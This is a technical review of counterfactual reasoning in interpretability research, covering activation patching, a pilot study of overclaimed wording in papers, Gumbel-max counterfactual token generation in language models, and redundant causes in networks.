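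One can argue the opposing case from premises in two works that treat a network as a causal model. McGrath and colleagues take the input as the only outside cause of a deterministic network, define every effect for one given input, and write that investigators know the causal model "with complete certainty". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise treats a network with an input distribution as a structural causal model, and includes counterfactual queries among those an explanation might have to answer. If the network is the complete model and the recorded input fixes everything outside it, rerunning that input with one activation changed gives the exact counterfactual answer.

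### One activation and one recorded input

The opposing argument is right for a single activation in a deterministic network when the whole input is recorded. The weights and the input determine every activation, so there is no further internal state to infer, and the recomputation step is an ordinary forward pass.

In the Eiffel Tower example, every path from the input to the output passes through the activations of layer 5, taken across all token positions. If the two prompts have the same number of tokens, replacing all of these activations with those from the Colosseum run therefore makes the rest of the run identical to the Colosseum run, including the model's answer. Replacing only some of them mixes the two runs, but the rerun still has exactly one result.

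Joshi and colleagues' definitions lead to the same conclusion. They define a counterfactual output as the one the model would have produced under the intervention with all other external factors held fixed, which is exactly what a rerun on the same input computes. They also place both questions about a single jailbroken prompt (one that got past a model's safeguards) and patching that concerns one particular prompt on the counterfactual level. They leave open when patching and counterfactual conditioning coincide in transformers. Their objection is therefore much stronger against the usual uses of patching, in which researchers average results over prompts or draw conclusions about concepts and mechanisms.

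They also ask whether anyone can construct tasks on which interventional and counterfactual answers provably diverge. The rules Y = B and Y = A xor B, compared earlier, are an example when the experimenter can set A and observe Y but never sees B.

Joshi and colleagues are right that a counterfactual needs a statement of what stays fixed, even in a fully known network. By default, the outside causes stay fixed and later activations respond to the change. McGrath and colleagues call the result the total effect of changing an activation. To measure the direct effect instead, the investigator resets all the other activations to their recorded values. For example, suppose X is 0 in a run of the small linear model with L = X, M = X + L and Y = L + M. If L had been 1, M would have been 1 and Y would have been 2. With M held at its recorded value of 0, Y would have been 1. Both answers are exact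 for this run, so anyone reporting a patching experiment has to state which effect they measured.

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* treats patching between a clean and a corrupted run as a way to answer counterfactual questions, such as whether a behaviour would remain if everything except one subcircuit had been different. It also objects that Pearl's framework describes a single world, whereas swapping activations compares two runs. However, nested counterfactuals already cover this case, because the value from the other run can be computed first and then treated as a constant.

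### When the input or the noise is missing

The exact answer requires the complete input. For a deployed language model, this includes the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation, any documents the model retrieved and the user's last message. If part of the input is missing, the inference step is needed again and the answer depends on the input distribution.

In the earlier AND network query, where only A = 0 was recorded, the answer was a probability of 0.2. An investigator who guesses the input and reruns the network on it with A forced to 1 gets a definite 0 or 1 instead. That result is exact for the guessed input, but the investigator does not know whether it applies to the recorded run.

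Failing to reuse the original run's noise causes an error that is easier to overlook, because the rerun uses the right input. Suppose that a random fault reverses the AND network's output in 10 per cent of runs, and that a run on the input (0,1) outputs 1. Without the fault the output would have been 0, so the fault must have occurred. If A had been 1, the network would have computed 1, and the same fault would have turned it into 0. The counterfactual probability of an output of 1 is therefore 0. But a rerun with A forced to 1 and fresh noise outputs 1 in 90 per cent of cases, which is the interventional probability for this input.

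McGrath and colleagues treat noise as an outside cause, which implies that an investigator should store the random numbers along with the input. Here the investigator could determine the noise from the recorded output, but usually several noise values fit the record, and the investigator has to work out how likely each one is.

### Averages over prompts

Averaging discards the information that makes a result counterfactual. If Y_a(u) is the output on input u when A is forced to a, then

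Σᵤ P(u) · 1[Y_a(u) = y] = P(y | do(a)),

where 1[...] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A researcher who patches a thousand randomly sampled prompts has a thousand counterfactual answers. A paper that reports only their mean reports an interventional quantity, and for such papers the label that Joshi and colleagues use is correct. It is also how they write the evidence from patching in their formulas, as an expectation over prompts.

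Some averages remain counterfactual because the researcher chose the prompts based on what the model did on them. Forcing A to 1 in the AND network gives a mean output of 0.5 over all inputs, but 1/6 over the inputs on which Y was originally 0. The second average depends on both the original and the altered output of the same run, so separate samples of altered and unaltered runs are not enough to calculate it. Researchers who patch only the prompts that a model answers correctly compute this kind of average.

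The ablation experiments by McGrath and colleagues similarly depend on the original run. On each prompt they found the token that the unaltered model ranked highest, then measured how much ablating a layer changed that token's score. They replaced the layer's activations with its activations on each of 15 other prompts, and the effects varied substantially. Each prompt therefore has 15 counterfactual answers for a layer, one for each replacement. They plotted the results for individual prompts as well as the average, showing how far a typical prompt departs from the mean.

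### When the variable is a human concept

Many questions about language models concern a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, rather than an activation, and the network's equations contain no variable for that concept. According to Joshi and colleagues, causal representation learning, a field that tries to recover causal variables from raw data, usually assumes that human-interpretable variables c produce the observed text x through an unknown process g, so x = g(c). The network only processes x after g has produced it, so knowing every weight is not enough to work out which words would have been different if the review had been negative.

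A version of the AND network shows how much this matters. Suppose that a concept C is 1 in half of all texts and that the first input bit always equals C. There are two possible accounts of the second bit:

- Reversal: the bit equals C, except that an unrelated event reverses it with probability 0.2.
- Coin: with probability 0.6 the bit copies C, and otherwise a fair coin sets it.

Both accounts give the usual input distribution, with the bits equal in 80 per cent of runs. Under both, setting C to 1 makes the second bit 1 with probability 0.8. They differ on what Y would have been in a run on (0,0) had C been 1. On the reversal account, no reversal occurred in that run, so the input would have been (1,1) and Y would certainly have been 1. On the coin account, the second bit was a copy of C with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Otherwise the coin set it to 0 and would still have done so had C been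 1. Y would therefore have been 1 with probability 0.75.

The two cases have the same network and the same recorded input, but different answers. So counterfactuals about concepts do need a further structural model, and the missing part of that model lies outside the network.

A researcher can instead patch an internal direction labelled "sentiment". This gives an exact counterfactual about the direction, but we need separate evidence that the direction represents sentiment. Joshi and colleagues point out that if the honest texts in a dataset are also the formal ones, the same direction could be labelled "honesty" or "formality". They describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. Under stated assumptions, this method provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together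 in the pairs, it cannot separate them. The guarantee also covers only what the activations represent, so showing that the model uses a concept still requires an intervention.

### A pilot study of how papers word their claims

Joshi and colleagues measured how often wording goes beyond evidence in 186 claims from 50 papers about the internals of models. They used a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to judge which of Pearl's levels each claim's method could support and which level its wording implied. The codebook treats probing as observational and patching and ablation as interventional. For wording, it counts phrases such as "correlates with" as observational, "mediates" as interventional, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual.

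Of the 185 scored claims, 99 (53.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 44 to 63) had wording above the level of the method. The wording was one level too high in 76 claims and two levels too high in 23, typically where a paper reported a probe's success as something the model "encodes". The problem was about as common outside abstracts (52.9 per cent) as in them (53.3 per cent). The average rate was 64 per cent for papers on circuit discovery and 35 per cent for papers on practical applications.

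The estimate depends heavily on who does the coding and how:

| Coding | Claims with wording above the evidence (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, working interactively with human oversight | 53.5 |
| The same results, with conventional phrases such as "the circuit" excused | 47.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with one fixed prompt per claim | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek V3, the lowest of seven models | 34.4 |
| Mistral Large, the highest of seven models | 65.6 |

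The researchers decided in advance to require agreement among the seven models above 0.6 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The models scored 0.66 when judging methods but only 0.56 when judging wording. All seven had learned from overlapping text, so even good agreement could reflect a shared bias. A check of 43 claims against the original papers led to corrections in 16 per cent of them, mostly about where in the paper the claim appeared.

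The study measures how a reader could take a sentence at face value. It gave a hedged claim ("may encode") the same level as a confident one, and did not change the score if the paper qualified the claim later. Joshi and colleagues state that the figure is not evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable. They chose papers to cover the main types of method, without formal stratification, so the percentage may not hold for the whole field.

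A more basic difficulty is that Joshi and colleagues put several kinds of claim on their counterfactual level. "The circuit" implies that no other circuit would do, which is a claim about uniqueness, not about what would have happened in a particular run. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that a gap between finding one circuit and finding the only one is not a mismatch of levels. They also place "encodes" on the counterfactual level when scoring claims, but on the observational level in their checklist for researchers. Interchange interventions are interventional in the codebook and counterfactual in the checklist. In the abstract on the ICML website, they define counterfactuals as "predictions of behaviour on unseen examples", which is a question of generalisation.

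The one-level gaps typically come from papers that describe patching results with words such as "performs", "encodes" or "the circuit". These words need not refer to what a single run would have done, so the 53.5 per cent figure does not measure how often researchers mistake the effect of an intervention for a counterfactual about a single run.

### Supposing that the input had been different

"If A had been 0" can also mean that a different input made A equal 0, without anyone overwriting A or changing any function in the network. This is called a backtracking counterfactual because the reasoning goes back from the activation to its causes (Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues, *Backtracking Counterfactuals*).

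The two readings can give opposite answers. In the copy network with X = 1, both hidden units and Y are 1. Forcing A to 0 leaves B at 1, so Y is still 1. On the backtracking reading, A could have been 0 only if X had been 0, in which case B and Y would also have been 0.

When several inputs produce the desired activation, backtracking needs a rule for choosing among them. Let q(u* | u) be the probability that u* would have been the input in place of the actual input u. The probability that Y would have been y, had A been a, is then

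If u* is drawn from q(u* | u), the probability that Y = y given A = a is the sum of q(u* | u) over inputs u* that give both A = a and Y = y, divided by the sum of q(u* | u) over all inputs u* that give A = a.

Two inputs in the AND network, (1,1) and (1,0), give A = 1. The table compares forcing with two possible rules for backtracking. One rule picks the input that differs from the original in the fewest bits, and the other draws a new input from the input distribution.

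| Original input | Y if A is forced to 1 | Y on the nearest input with A = 1 | Probability that Y = 1 on a new input with A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

Drawing a new input ignores the original run and gives the observational probability P(Y=1 | A=1). Choosing the nearest input gives the same answers as forcing here, because each hidden unit has its own input bit. Changing X1 changes A and leaves B alone, which produces the same state as forcing. In general, the two readings must agree whenever the alternative input and forcing produce the same values on a set of activations that cuts every path to the output. No input can match forcing in this way in the copy network with X = 1, because A and B always change together.

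Backtracking only puts the network into states that some input produces, but it cannot separate a unit's influence from that of anything that varies with it. If the copy network's output rule were Y = B, A would have no influence on Y, but the backtracking answer would still be that Y would have been 0 if A had been 0. All four output rules considered earlier for this network give the same backtracking answers.

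### Moving the input until neurons fall silent

Bleher applied this reading to small ReLU networks, in order to find groups of neurons that jointly represent a feature. Bleher presents the method as an implementation of Pearl's three steps, but it replaces the forcing step with a change of input and leaves the network's equations intact. It works as follows:

1. Choose an input and a group of neurons to suppress.
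2. Compute the matrix J, which describes how the active neurons in the group respond to small changes in the input.
3. Move the input a small distance in the direction v = J⁺u. The vector u lowers all the active neurons at the same rate, and J⁺, the pseudoinverse of J, selects the shortest input change that achieves this or comes closest to it.
4. Recompute all the activations, and repeat until every neuron in the group is at 0.
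5. Test whether some other neuron has changed by more than a set margin across a sample of inputs. If so, record a link from the group to that neuron.

The preference for short steps serves as q. This preference is a convention, since many paths through input space can switch off the same neurons. On the input (1,1), suppressing A in the AND network moves X1 from 1 to 0 and leaves X2 unchanged, so Y falls to 0, as it does under forcing. In the copy network, suppressing A also suppresses B.

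Bleher tested the method on networks with seven or eight hidden neurons that classify points in the plane by quadrant. In one hand-built network, four first-layer neurons detect whether each coordinate is positive or negative. The links that appeared after the least suppression connected each quadrant's neuron with its two detectors, as the design would suggest. But these links ran in both directions, even though a later neuron in a feedforward network cannot influence an earlier one. The backward links arise because any input change that silences a quadrant's neuron tends to silence its detectors too.

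Only 40 per cent of the links between pairs of neurons in this network ran from a neuron to one it feeds directly. Across the two hand-built networks, Bleher compared such links with the circuits found by established search methods. In 26 of 32 comparisons, the circuit contained all the links.

The results for trained networks are harder to interpret. The structures found in them contained up to 365 elements (neurons, links and larger groups), compared with at most 23 in the hand-built networks. But networks with random weights gave structures of similar size, so the size of a structure does not show that training produced it. Bleher also leaves open whether the larger groups reflect real joint effects, because the test does not compare the effect of suppressing several neurons at once with the effects of suppressing each one alone. The number of candidate groups grows so fast with the number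 of neurons that the method cannot yet handle large models.

### Which questions suit which reading

Forcing suits questions about what a component does or what an edit would have done. Suppose a developer wants to know whether clamping a feature in a deployed model would have prevented a particular harmful answer. The clamp would not have changed the user's prompt, so the developer should rerun that prompt with the feature clamped. A different prompt would change other activations that the clamp leaves alone.

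Backtracking suits questions about what else would have been different in a normal run. For example, a monitor reads an activation and raises an alarm without overwriting anything. If someone asks whether the answer would have been harmless had the monitor's reading been low, they are usually asking about other prompts that give a low reading. The same goes for someone who asks how a user could have phrased a request to avoid a refusal.

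Some common questions can be read either way. Joshi and colleagues' example of a counterfactual query is whether a behaviour would still have occurred if a specific internal feature had been absent. In the copy network with X = 1, the answer for feature A is yes if the input stays the same, and no if A is absent because the input was different.

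## Counterfactuals for text produced by random sampling

Rerunning a prompt with one activation changed gives an exact counterfactual when the network is deterministic, but most language models generate text by random sampling. To generate each token, the network uses the text so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A separate piece of code, the sampler, draws the next token from those probabilities and adds it to the text, which becomes the input for the next step.

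The prompt alone determines the activations before the model samples the first token. Later activations also depend on the tokens sampled so far, so two runs on the same prompt can differ in their activations as well as their text. The external causes of a generated text are therefore the prompt and the random numbers used to sample each token.

### Fresh noise and the original noise

Rerunning an altered model with fresh random numbers gives an interventional probability, not a counterfactual one, as in the earlier example of the AND network with a random fault. If nobody alters the model, for instance, the counterfactual answer must be the original answer, but a rerun with fresh random numbers will usually produce a different one.

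*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with an example. A model generates an answer that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. Someone then changes "blue" to "purple", and the model generates the rest again. With fresh noise, the new text might thank the user for asking, while with the original noise it might describe purple as the colour of lavender, which keeps the structure of the first answer.

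Suppose a model has only two tokens, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and steering changes these to 0.3 and 0.7. In the original run, the model produced token 1. With fresh noise, the steered model produces token 1 with probability 0.3, whatever happened in the original run. The counterfactual instead reuses the original noise, so its probability depends on what fraction of the random numbers that gave token 1 before steering still give it afterwards. That fraction depends on how the sampler turns random numbers into tokens.

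### The Gumbel-max construction

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed a causal model of random choice in order to ask whether particular patients would have survived under a different treatment policy. Two teams independently applied it to language models in 2024, Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. The sampler adds an independent random number g_v to the log-probability of each token v and picks the token with the largest total:

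token = argmax_v (log p_v + g_v).

The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, for which P(g ≤ x) = exp(−e⁻ˣ). A computer can generate one as g = −log(−log u), where u is a uniform random number between 0 and 1. With this noise, token v is sampled with probability exactly p_v. An intervention on the network changes the log-probabilities but not the noise.

In the two-token case, token 1 wins when g₁ − g₂ is greater than log(p₂/p₁). Steering raises this threshold from −0.41 to 0.85. The difference g₁ − g₂ exceeds the lower threshold with probability 0.6 and the higher one with probability 0.3, and whenever it exceeds the higher one it also exceeds the lower one. So

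P(token 1 stays | token 1 observed) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

If the model had originally produced token 2, it would certainly produce it again, because the difference was already below the lower threshold. Averaging over the two original tokens gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is the interventional probability of token 1.

There is also a formula for larger vocabularies. If an intervention changes the probabilities from p to p′, then

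P(token i stays | token i observed) = 1 / (pᵢ Σⱼ max(pⱼ/pᵢ, p′ⱼ/p′ᵢ)).

To derive it, let Eⱼ = exp(−gⱼ), which has an exponential distribution with mean 1. Token i beats token j both before and after the change when Eⱼ is greater than Eᵢ times the larger of the two ratios. The probability that this holds for every other token is 1 divided by the sum. Dividing that probability by pᵢ gives the probability conditional on having observed token i. For the two tokens above, the sum is 1 + 7/3 = 10/3, which again gives 0.5.

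### Recovering the noise from a finished text

An investigator who has the original noise can reuse it. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at every step. In the software they used, this takes 16 integers per step, whereas saving the noise itself would take one value for every token in the vocabulary. Saving only the initial seed is not enough if the rerun starts partway through the text, because a later step would then get the first step's noise.

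If nobody saved the noise, the investigator has to infer it from the text. Ravfogel and colleagues do this at each position, using the probabilities that the original model gave there:

1. Draw the winning token's total, log pᵢ + gᵢ, from the standard Gumbel distribution. Its distribution is the same whichever token won.
2. Draw every other token's total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's log-probability and cut off at the winning total.
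3. Subtract each token's log-probability from its total to get its noise.
4. Add the noise to the altered model's log-probabilities and pick the largest total.

For step 2, *TACC* (2026), a paper on causal models with discrete outcomes, gives an exact formula for the draw, μ − log(e^(μ−b) − log V), where μ is the shift, b is the cut-off and V is a uniform random number.

In the two-token case, the first two steps might give totals of 0.40 for token 1 and −1.30 for token 2. The noise values are then 0.91 and −0.38. After steering, the totals are −0.29 and −0.74, so token 1 is still chosen. If token 2's original total had been −0.20, its noise would have been 0.72 and its new total 0.36, so token 2 would have been chosen instead. Over many repetitions, token 1 is still chosen half of the time. A text therefore has a distribution of possible counterfactuals unless its noise values are known,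 in which case it has exactly one.

The altered model generates each token based on the new text so far, so a single change can alter everything after it. Even if each token had a 97 per cent chance of staying the same, a 25-token passage would be unchanged only 47 per cent of the time. The method also matches noise to text by position. If the new text gains or loses a word, the noise originally used to sample a noun may be used to sample a verb.

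### Another sampler gives another counterfactual

Inverse-cumulative sampling is an older way to draw a token. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, in a fixed order, with each segment as long as that token's probability. It then draws one uniform random number from the interval and outputs the token whose segment contains it.

Suppose three tokens are equally likely and an intervention changes their probabilities to 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The two samplers then give different counterfactuals.

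| Token observed | New token with Gumbel-max | New token with inverse-cumulative sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always 1 | Always 1 |
| 2 | 2 with probability 0.75, otherwise 1 | Always 1 |
| 3 | 1 with probability 0.75, otherwise 2 | Always 2 |

With inverse-cumulative sampling, token 2 never stays, because its original stretch, from 1/3 to 2/3, belongs entirely to token 1 after the intervention. With Gumbel-max, the sum in the formula is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, and the probability that token 2 stays is 1/(4/3) = 0.75. Both samplers produce the three tokens with the same probabilities, before and after the intervention, so it is impossible to tell from fresh samples, however many, which one a system uses.

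The result also depends on the order of the tokens. If token 2 came first or last in the list instead of in the middle, inverse-cumulative sampling would always keep it.

Oberst and Sontag object that this method can change an outcome to one that the intervention made less likely. In their example, an intervention changes the probabilities of four outcomes from 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If outcome 2 occurred originally, inverse-cumulative sampling in numerical order changes it to outcome 3, even though outcome 3's probability fell and outcome 2's stayed the same. To rule this out, they propose a condition called counterfactual stability, under which an observed outcome i can change to j only if the intervention multiplies j's probability by a larger factor than i's. Gumbel-max meets this condition. In their example, it keeps outcome 2 with probability 0.77 and otherwise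 changes it to outcome 4.

Stability does not determine the answer, though, because both samplers satisfy it in the three-token example and still give different answers. Ravfogel and colleagues offer a further argument for Gumbel-max. When there are more than two tokens, a sampler that adds independent noise from the same distribution to each log-probability and picks the largest total must use Gumbel noise. They justify assuming this kind of sampler mainly by its long use in research on human choice, and acknowledge that other stable samplers exist. Chatzi and colleagues cite Haugh and Singal, who argue that even stability needs to be justified for each application.

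When a model runs on a known system, an investigator can read the sampler's code, so none of these arguments is needed. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, implements Gumbel-max. If a service uses another sampler, that sampler determines the counterfactuals, however odd they look. Gumbel-max becomes an assumption when the sampler is unknown or a person wrote the text. If the probabilities are also uncertain, the answer becomes a range. For decision processes, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) gives lower and upper bounds on the Gumbel-max answer.

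*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) raises a separate concern. Reusing the noise makes the observed token more likely than it would be with fresh noise, unless the token's probability is 0 or 1. Suppose a model answers "Yes" when asked whether a chemical is safe, and the intervention changes the question to whether it is dangerous. Reusing the noise favours "Yes" again, even though "Yes" would now mean that the chemical is dangerous. The result is still correct as a counterfactual about tokens, but whether the model's judgement would have changed is a question about a different variable.

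### Changing a word in the text

Chatzi and colleagues tested their method on Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. They generated answers to 2,000 questions from a collection of real chatbot conversations. They then edited each answer in two separate trials, replacing one random token in the first half or one in the second, and had the model regenerate everything after the replacement. For both models, the new text was closer to the original when the model reused the original sampling noise than when it drew fresh noise. They measured closeness by edit distance, the number of single-character or single-token changes needed to turn one text into the other, scaled by length.

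The result also held with the sampler restricted to the most likely tokens, a restriction that can break counterfactual stability. With inverse-cumulative sampling in Llama, reusing the noise gave more similar text than fresh noise did, but less similar text than Gumbel-max did. So the choice of sampler affects real text as well as small examples.

Small edits sometimes had large effects. In one story, Captain Lyra finds a treasure island and ends up alone and full of regret. When the researchers renamed her Maeve, the next sentence stayed the same, but the story ended with Maeve reunited with her lost love. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of her ship changed only the last few words. These are single examples, but the noise was the same in every version, so the differences come from how the model responded to the edits.

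The team also used the method to look for bias. They had Llama invent census records, of which 114 were usable. They then changed the sex of each fictional person and regenerated the rest of the record with the original noise. The men and women in the original records had the same median income. However, most of the men had the same or a lower income when changed to women, and most of the women had the same or a higher income when changed to men.

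The measured direct effect of sex on income, with attributes such as occupation kept at their original values, was moderate. The total effect was also moderate but varied more from person to person.

### Changing the model itself

The experiments by Ravfogel and colleagues are closer to interpretability research, because they alter the network and leave the prompt alone. They used GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B with three kinds of alteration:

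- Editing a fact in the weights of GPT2-XL with a method called MEMIT. One edit moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome, and another moved the home of koalas from Australia to New Zealand.
- Steering activations, either to make biographies of men resemble those of women or to encourage truthful answers.
- Instruction tuning, which trains a model further on examples of following instructions.

For each pair of models, they gave the original model the first five words of each of 500 Wikipedia sentences and let it write up to 25 more tokens. They then inferred the noise and used it to generate the counterfactual text from the altered model. Since few of these sentences were related to the alterations, a precise alteration should have left nearly all of them unchanged.

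The MEMIT edits changed the text least, with an edit distance of 10 to 15 per cent. The paper also prints five randomly chosen pairs of texts for each altered model. The two texts were identical in four of the five pairs after each MEMIT edit, but in none after steering or instruction tuning. In the one text that the koala edit changed, a species "native to south-eastern Mexico" became native to south-eastern Switzerland.

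The method reproduces the original text exactly if the model is unaltered, so any differences come from the alteration and not from chance. But the edit distance combines two effects. The alteration can change a token directly, and that new token can then change later ones, even at positions where the alteration alone would have had no effect. Feeding the altered model the original text at every step and counting how many tokens change would isolate the direct effect, as in the census experiment. Without that test, a distance of 15 per cent could reflect many small disturbances or a single early one.

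The truthfulness comparison may also include an effect of instruction tuning. The steered model was a published version of the instruction-tuned Llama, while the printed examples suggest that the base Llama wrote the original texts.

In a second experiment, the team collected 75 sentences by the original GPT2-XL that mentioned both Paris and the Louvre. Under the Louvre edit, 54.6 per cent of these sentences' counterfactuals placed the museum in Rome and 45.4 per cent still mentioned Paris. The edited model doesn't necessarily name Paris 45.4 per cent of the time, because the researchers selected sentences in which the original model had mentioned Paris, and reusing the noise favours the original word. Three of the 13 prompts also contained the word "Paris".

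Other details often changed along with the city. In one example, the Louvre was established in Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre in the original sentence, and in Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian in the counterfactual. Ravfogel and colleagues take such changes as a sign that the edit has side effects or that the model has spurious associations. The model could also have been keeping the sentence consistent, since a museum in Rome would probably have had a different founder.

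### Sharing noise between models and with human writers

Corvelo Benz and colleagues compare models by giving each one the same prompt and noise, treating the choice of model as the intervention. Sharing the noise changes how the models' answers are paired but leaves each model's distribution of answers the same.

Sharing noise between two models reduces the number of samples needed to compare them. In the two-token case, suppose token 1 is the right answer, and one model gives it with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.3. With separate noise, the difference between their scores on one question has a variance of 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45. With shared noise, the second model is never right when the first is wrong, so the difference is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 0.21, so a comparison of the same precision needs less than half as many samples. On standard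 tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75 per cent fewer samples with shared noise.

Shared noise can also change the result when judges pick the better of two models' answers. In the same example, the first model is right and the second wrong with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 if the noise is separate, but 0.3 if it is shared. Because these win rates depend on the joint distribution of the answers, rankings of three or more models can differ between separate and shared noise, even with unlimited samples.

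In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to human writing. To show a student a better version of the student's own text, they infer the noise that would have led a language model to write that text. They then ask the model for a version with a different score and reuse the noise at reduced strength. On summaries by school students, this raised similarity to the original from 0.324 to 0.391 on a scale from 0 to 1, while agreement with the requested score fell from 0.688 to 0.668. On essays by university students, similarity rose from 0.224 to 0.477, but agreement fell from 0.608 to 0.404.

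McNichols and colleagues say that their results are counterfactuals under a stand-in model of writing, not under the student's real process, since students do not write by adding Gumbel noise to a model's log-probabilities. Reducing the noise takes the method further from a true counterfactual. The summaries use noise at a tenth of its full strength, which may no longer reproduce the student's own text even if the request stays the same.

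### Rounding errors in served models

Saving the prompt, the weights and the sampler's noise may not be enough to reproduce a text from a commercial service. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum can affect its last digits. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Services process many users' requests together, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, so the same prompt can produce slightly different logits.

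Other requests in the same batch can slightly change the totals the sampler compares when it picks a token. Usually this doesn't affect the output, but if two tokens have almost equal totals, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the rest of the text may then diverge. This can happen even when the sampler uses no noise and always picks the most likely token. The other requests are therefore another outside cause that conversation logs don't normally include. An investigator can check for this effect by replaying the unaltered run first. If the replay doesn't reproduce the original text, a difference after an intervention may not be due to the intervention.

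## Redundant pathways and what the queries leave undecided

A researcher can have exact answers to all three kinds of question and still not know which part of a network produced an output. In the copy network with input X = 1, forcing just one hidden unit to 0 leaves the output on, because the other unit is enough, but forcing both to 0 turns it off.

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes at once, each sufficient without the others. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither throw caused the bottle to break. Mueller argues that, for the same reason, interpretability researchers systematically miss components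 that do the same job when they ablate them one at a time.

### Causes that single ablations miss

Overdetermination can occur without duplicate units. On the input (0,0), the AND network's output turns on only if both hidden units change, so either A = 0 or B = 0 is enough to keep it off.

Mueller argues that a redundant component's effect can be small enough to overlook, even if the continuous activations of real networks give every such component some effect. Suppose a later unit computes σ(4A + 4B − 2), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) levels off near 1. With A = B = 1, its value is 0.998. Zeroing either unit alone lowers it by only 0.117, but zeroing both lowers it by 0.878. Researchers often keep only the components whose effect exceeds some threshold, and a threshold of 0.2 would exclude both units.

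It is less clear how often simultaneous overdetermination occurs in large models. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated it in a large language model. Redundancy is common in trained networks, but when several components push an output the same way, their effects usually add up, so single ablations can detect each one.

Testing every set of components would solve the problem, but there are too many sets. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets of all sizes. Mueller suggests greedy searches, more varied data, and forcing inactive components to high values as well as ablating active ones. The last suggestion works well in the copy network, where forcing either unit to 1 on the input X = 0 turns the output on, so two interventions are enough to find both units.

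### Backup units

In a variant of the bottle story, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. This is preemption, in which one cause acts and another stands ready to replace it. A small network with input X = 0 or 1 can behave the same way. Let its main unit be M = X, its backup unit K = ReLU(X − M), and its output Y = M + K. On X = 1:

| Intervention | M | K | Y |
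|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| M forced to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| M forced to 0, K held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating M alone does not reveal M here, because the backup restores the whole effect. Mueller writes that simple ablations would find the main component in such a case, and would find the backup only after the main one is ablated, but that is true only if the backup restores just part of the effect.

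### Holding other units at chosen values

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation, meaning what caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion, to handle cases like these. Roughly, A = 1 is an actual cause of Y = 1 in a run if three conditions hold:

1. A and Y were both 1 in that run.
2. It is possible to hold some set of other variables at fixed values so that forcing A to a different value changes Y.
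3. The proposed cause has no unnecessary parts. This matters only when it consists of several variables.

Versions of the definition differ in which values the second condition allows the other variables to take. The 2005 version allows values they did not have in the run, as long as setting them to those values does not change Y while A keeps its recorded value. Halpern's 2015 version allows only recorded values.

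In the network with a backup, M = 1 is a cause of the output under both versions. Holding K at its recorded value of 0 stops K from compensating, so forcing M to 0 changes Y.

The two versions give different results for the copy network on X = 1. The 2005 version allows B to be held at 0, where Y follows A, so A = 1 is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is B = 1. The 2015 version requires B to stay at 1, which keeps the output on whatever A does, so the cause is the pair and each unit is only part of it. Under both versions, A = 1 is at least part of a cause, which a single ablation does not show.

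These verdicts rely on states that no input produces. The 2005 version must check the output at A = 1 and B = 0, while the 2015 version needs A = 0 and B = 1 to confirm that neither unit alone is a cause. Anyone who rejects evidence from such states therefore cannot use either verdict. The AND network on (0,0) avoids this difficulty because holding B at 1 makes Y follow A, and both states in that test occur naturally.

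### Dependence that does not carry along a chain

Mueller's second problem arises when researchers join separate effects into a chain, because counterfactual dependence is not transitive. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depended on ducking, and the ducking depended on the boulder, but survival did not depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved.

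The network with a backup has the same structure if X stands for the boulder, M for ducking and K for injury. M depends on X, and when X = 1, K depends on M, because forcing M to 0 raises K to 1. But K is 0 whether X is 0 or 1, because the direct path from X to K and the path through M cancel exactly.

Mueller cites two conditions from Halpern that together guarantee dependence carries from A through B to C. The first is that changes in A can bring B to every value it can take, and the second is that B lies on every path from A to C. The path X1 → A → Y in the AND network meets both conditions. The path X → M → K fails the second, because X also reaches K directly. Mueller expects individual neurons and attention heads to fail these conditions in most networks, because many units feed each neuron and many paths go around it.

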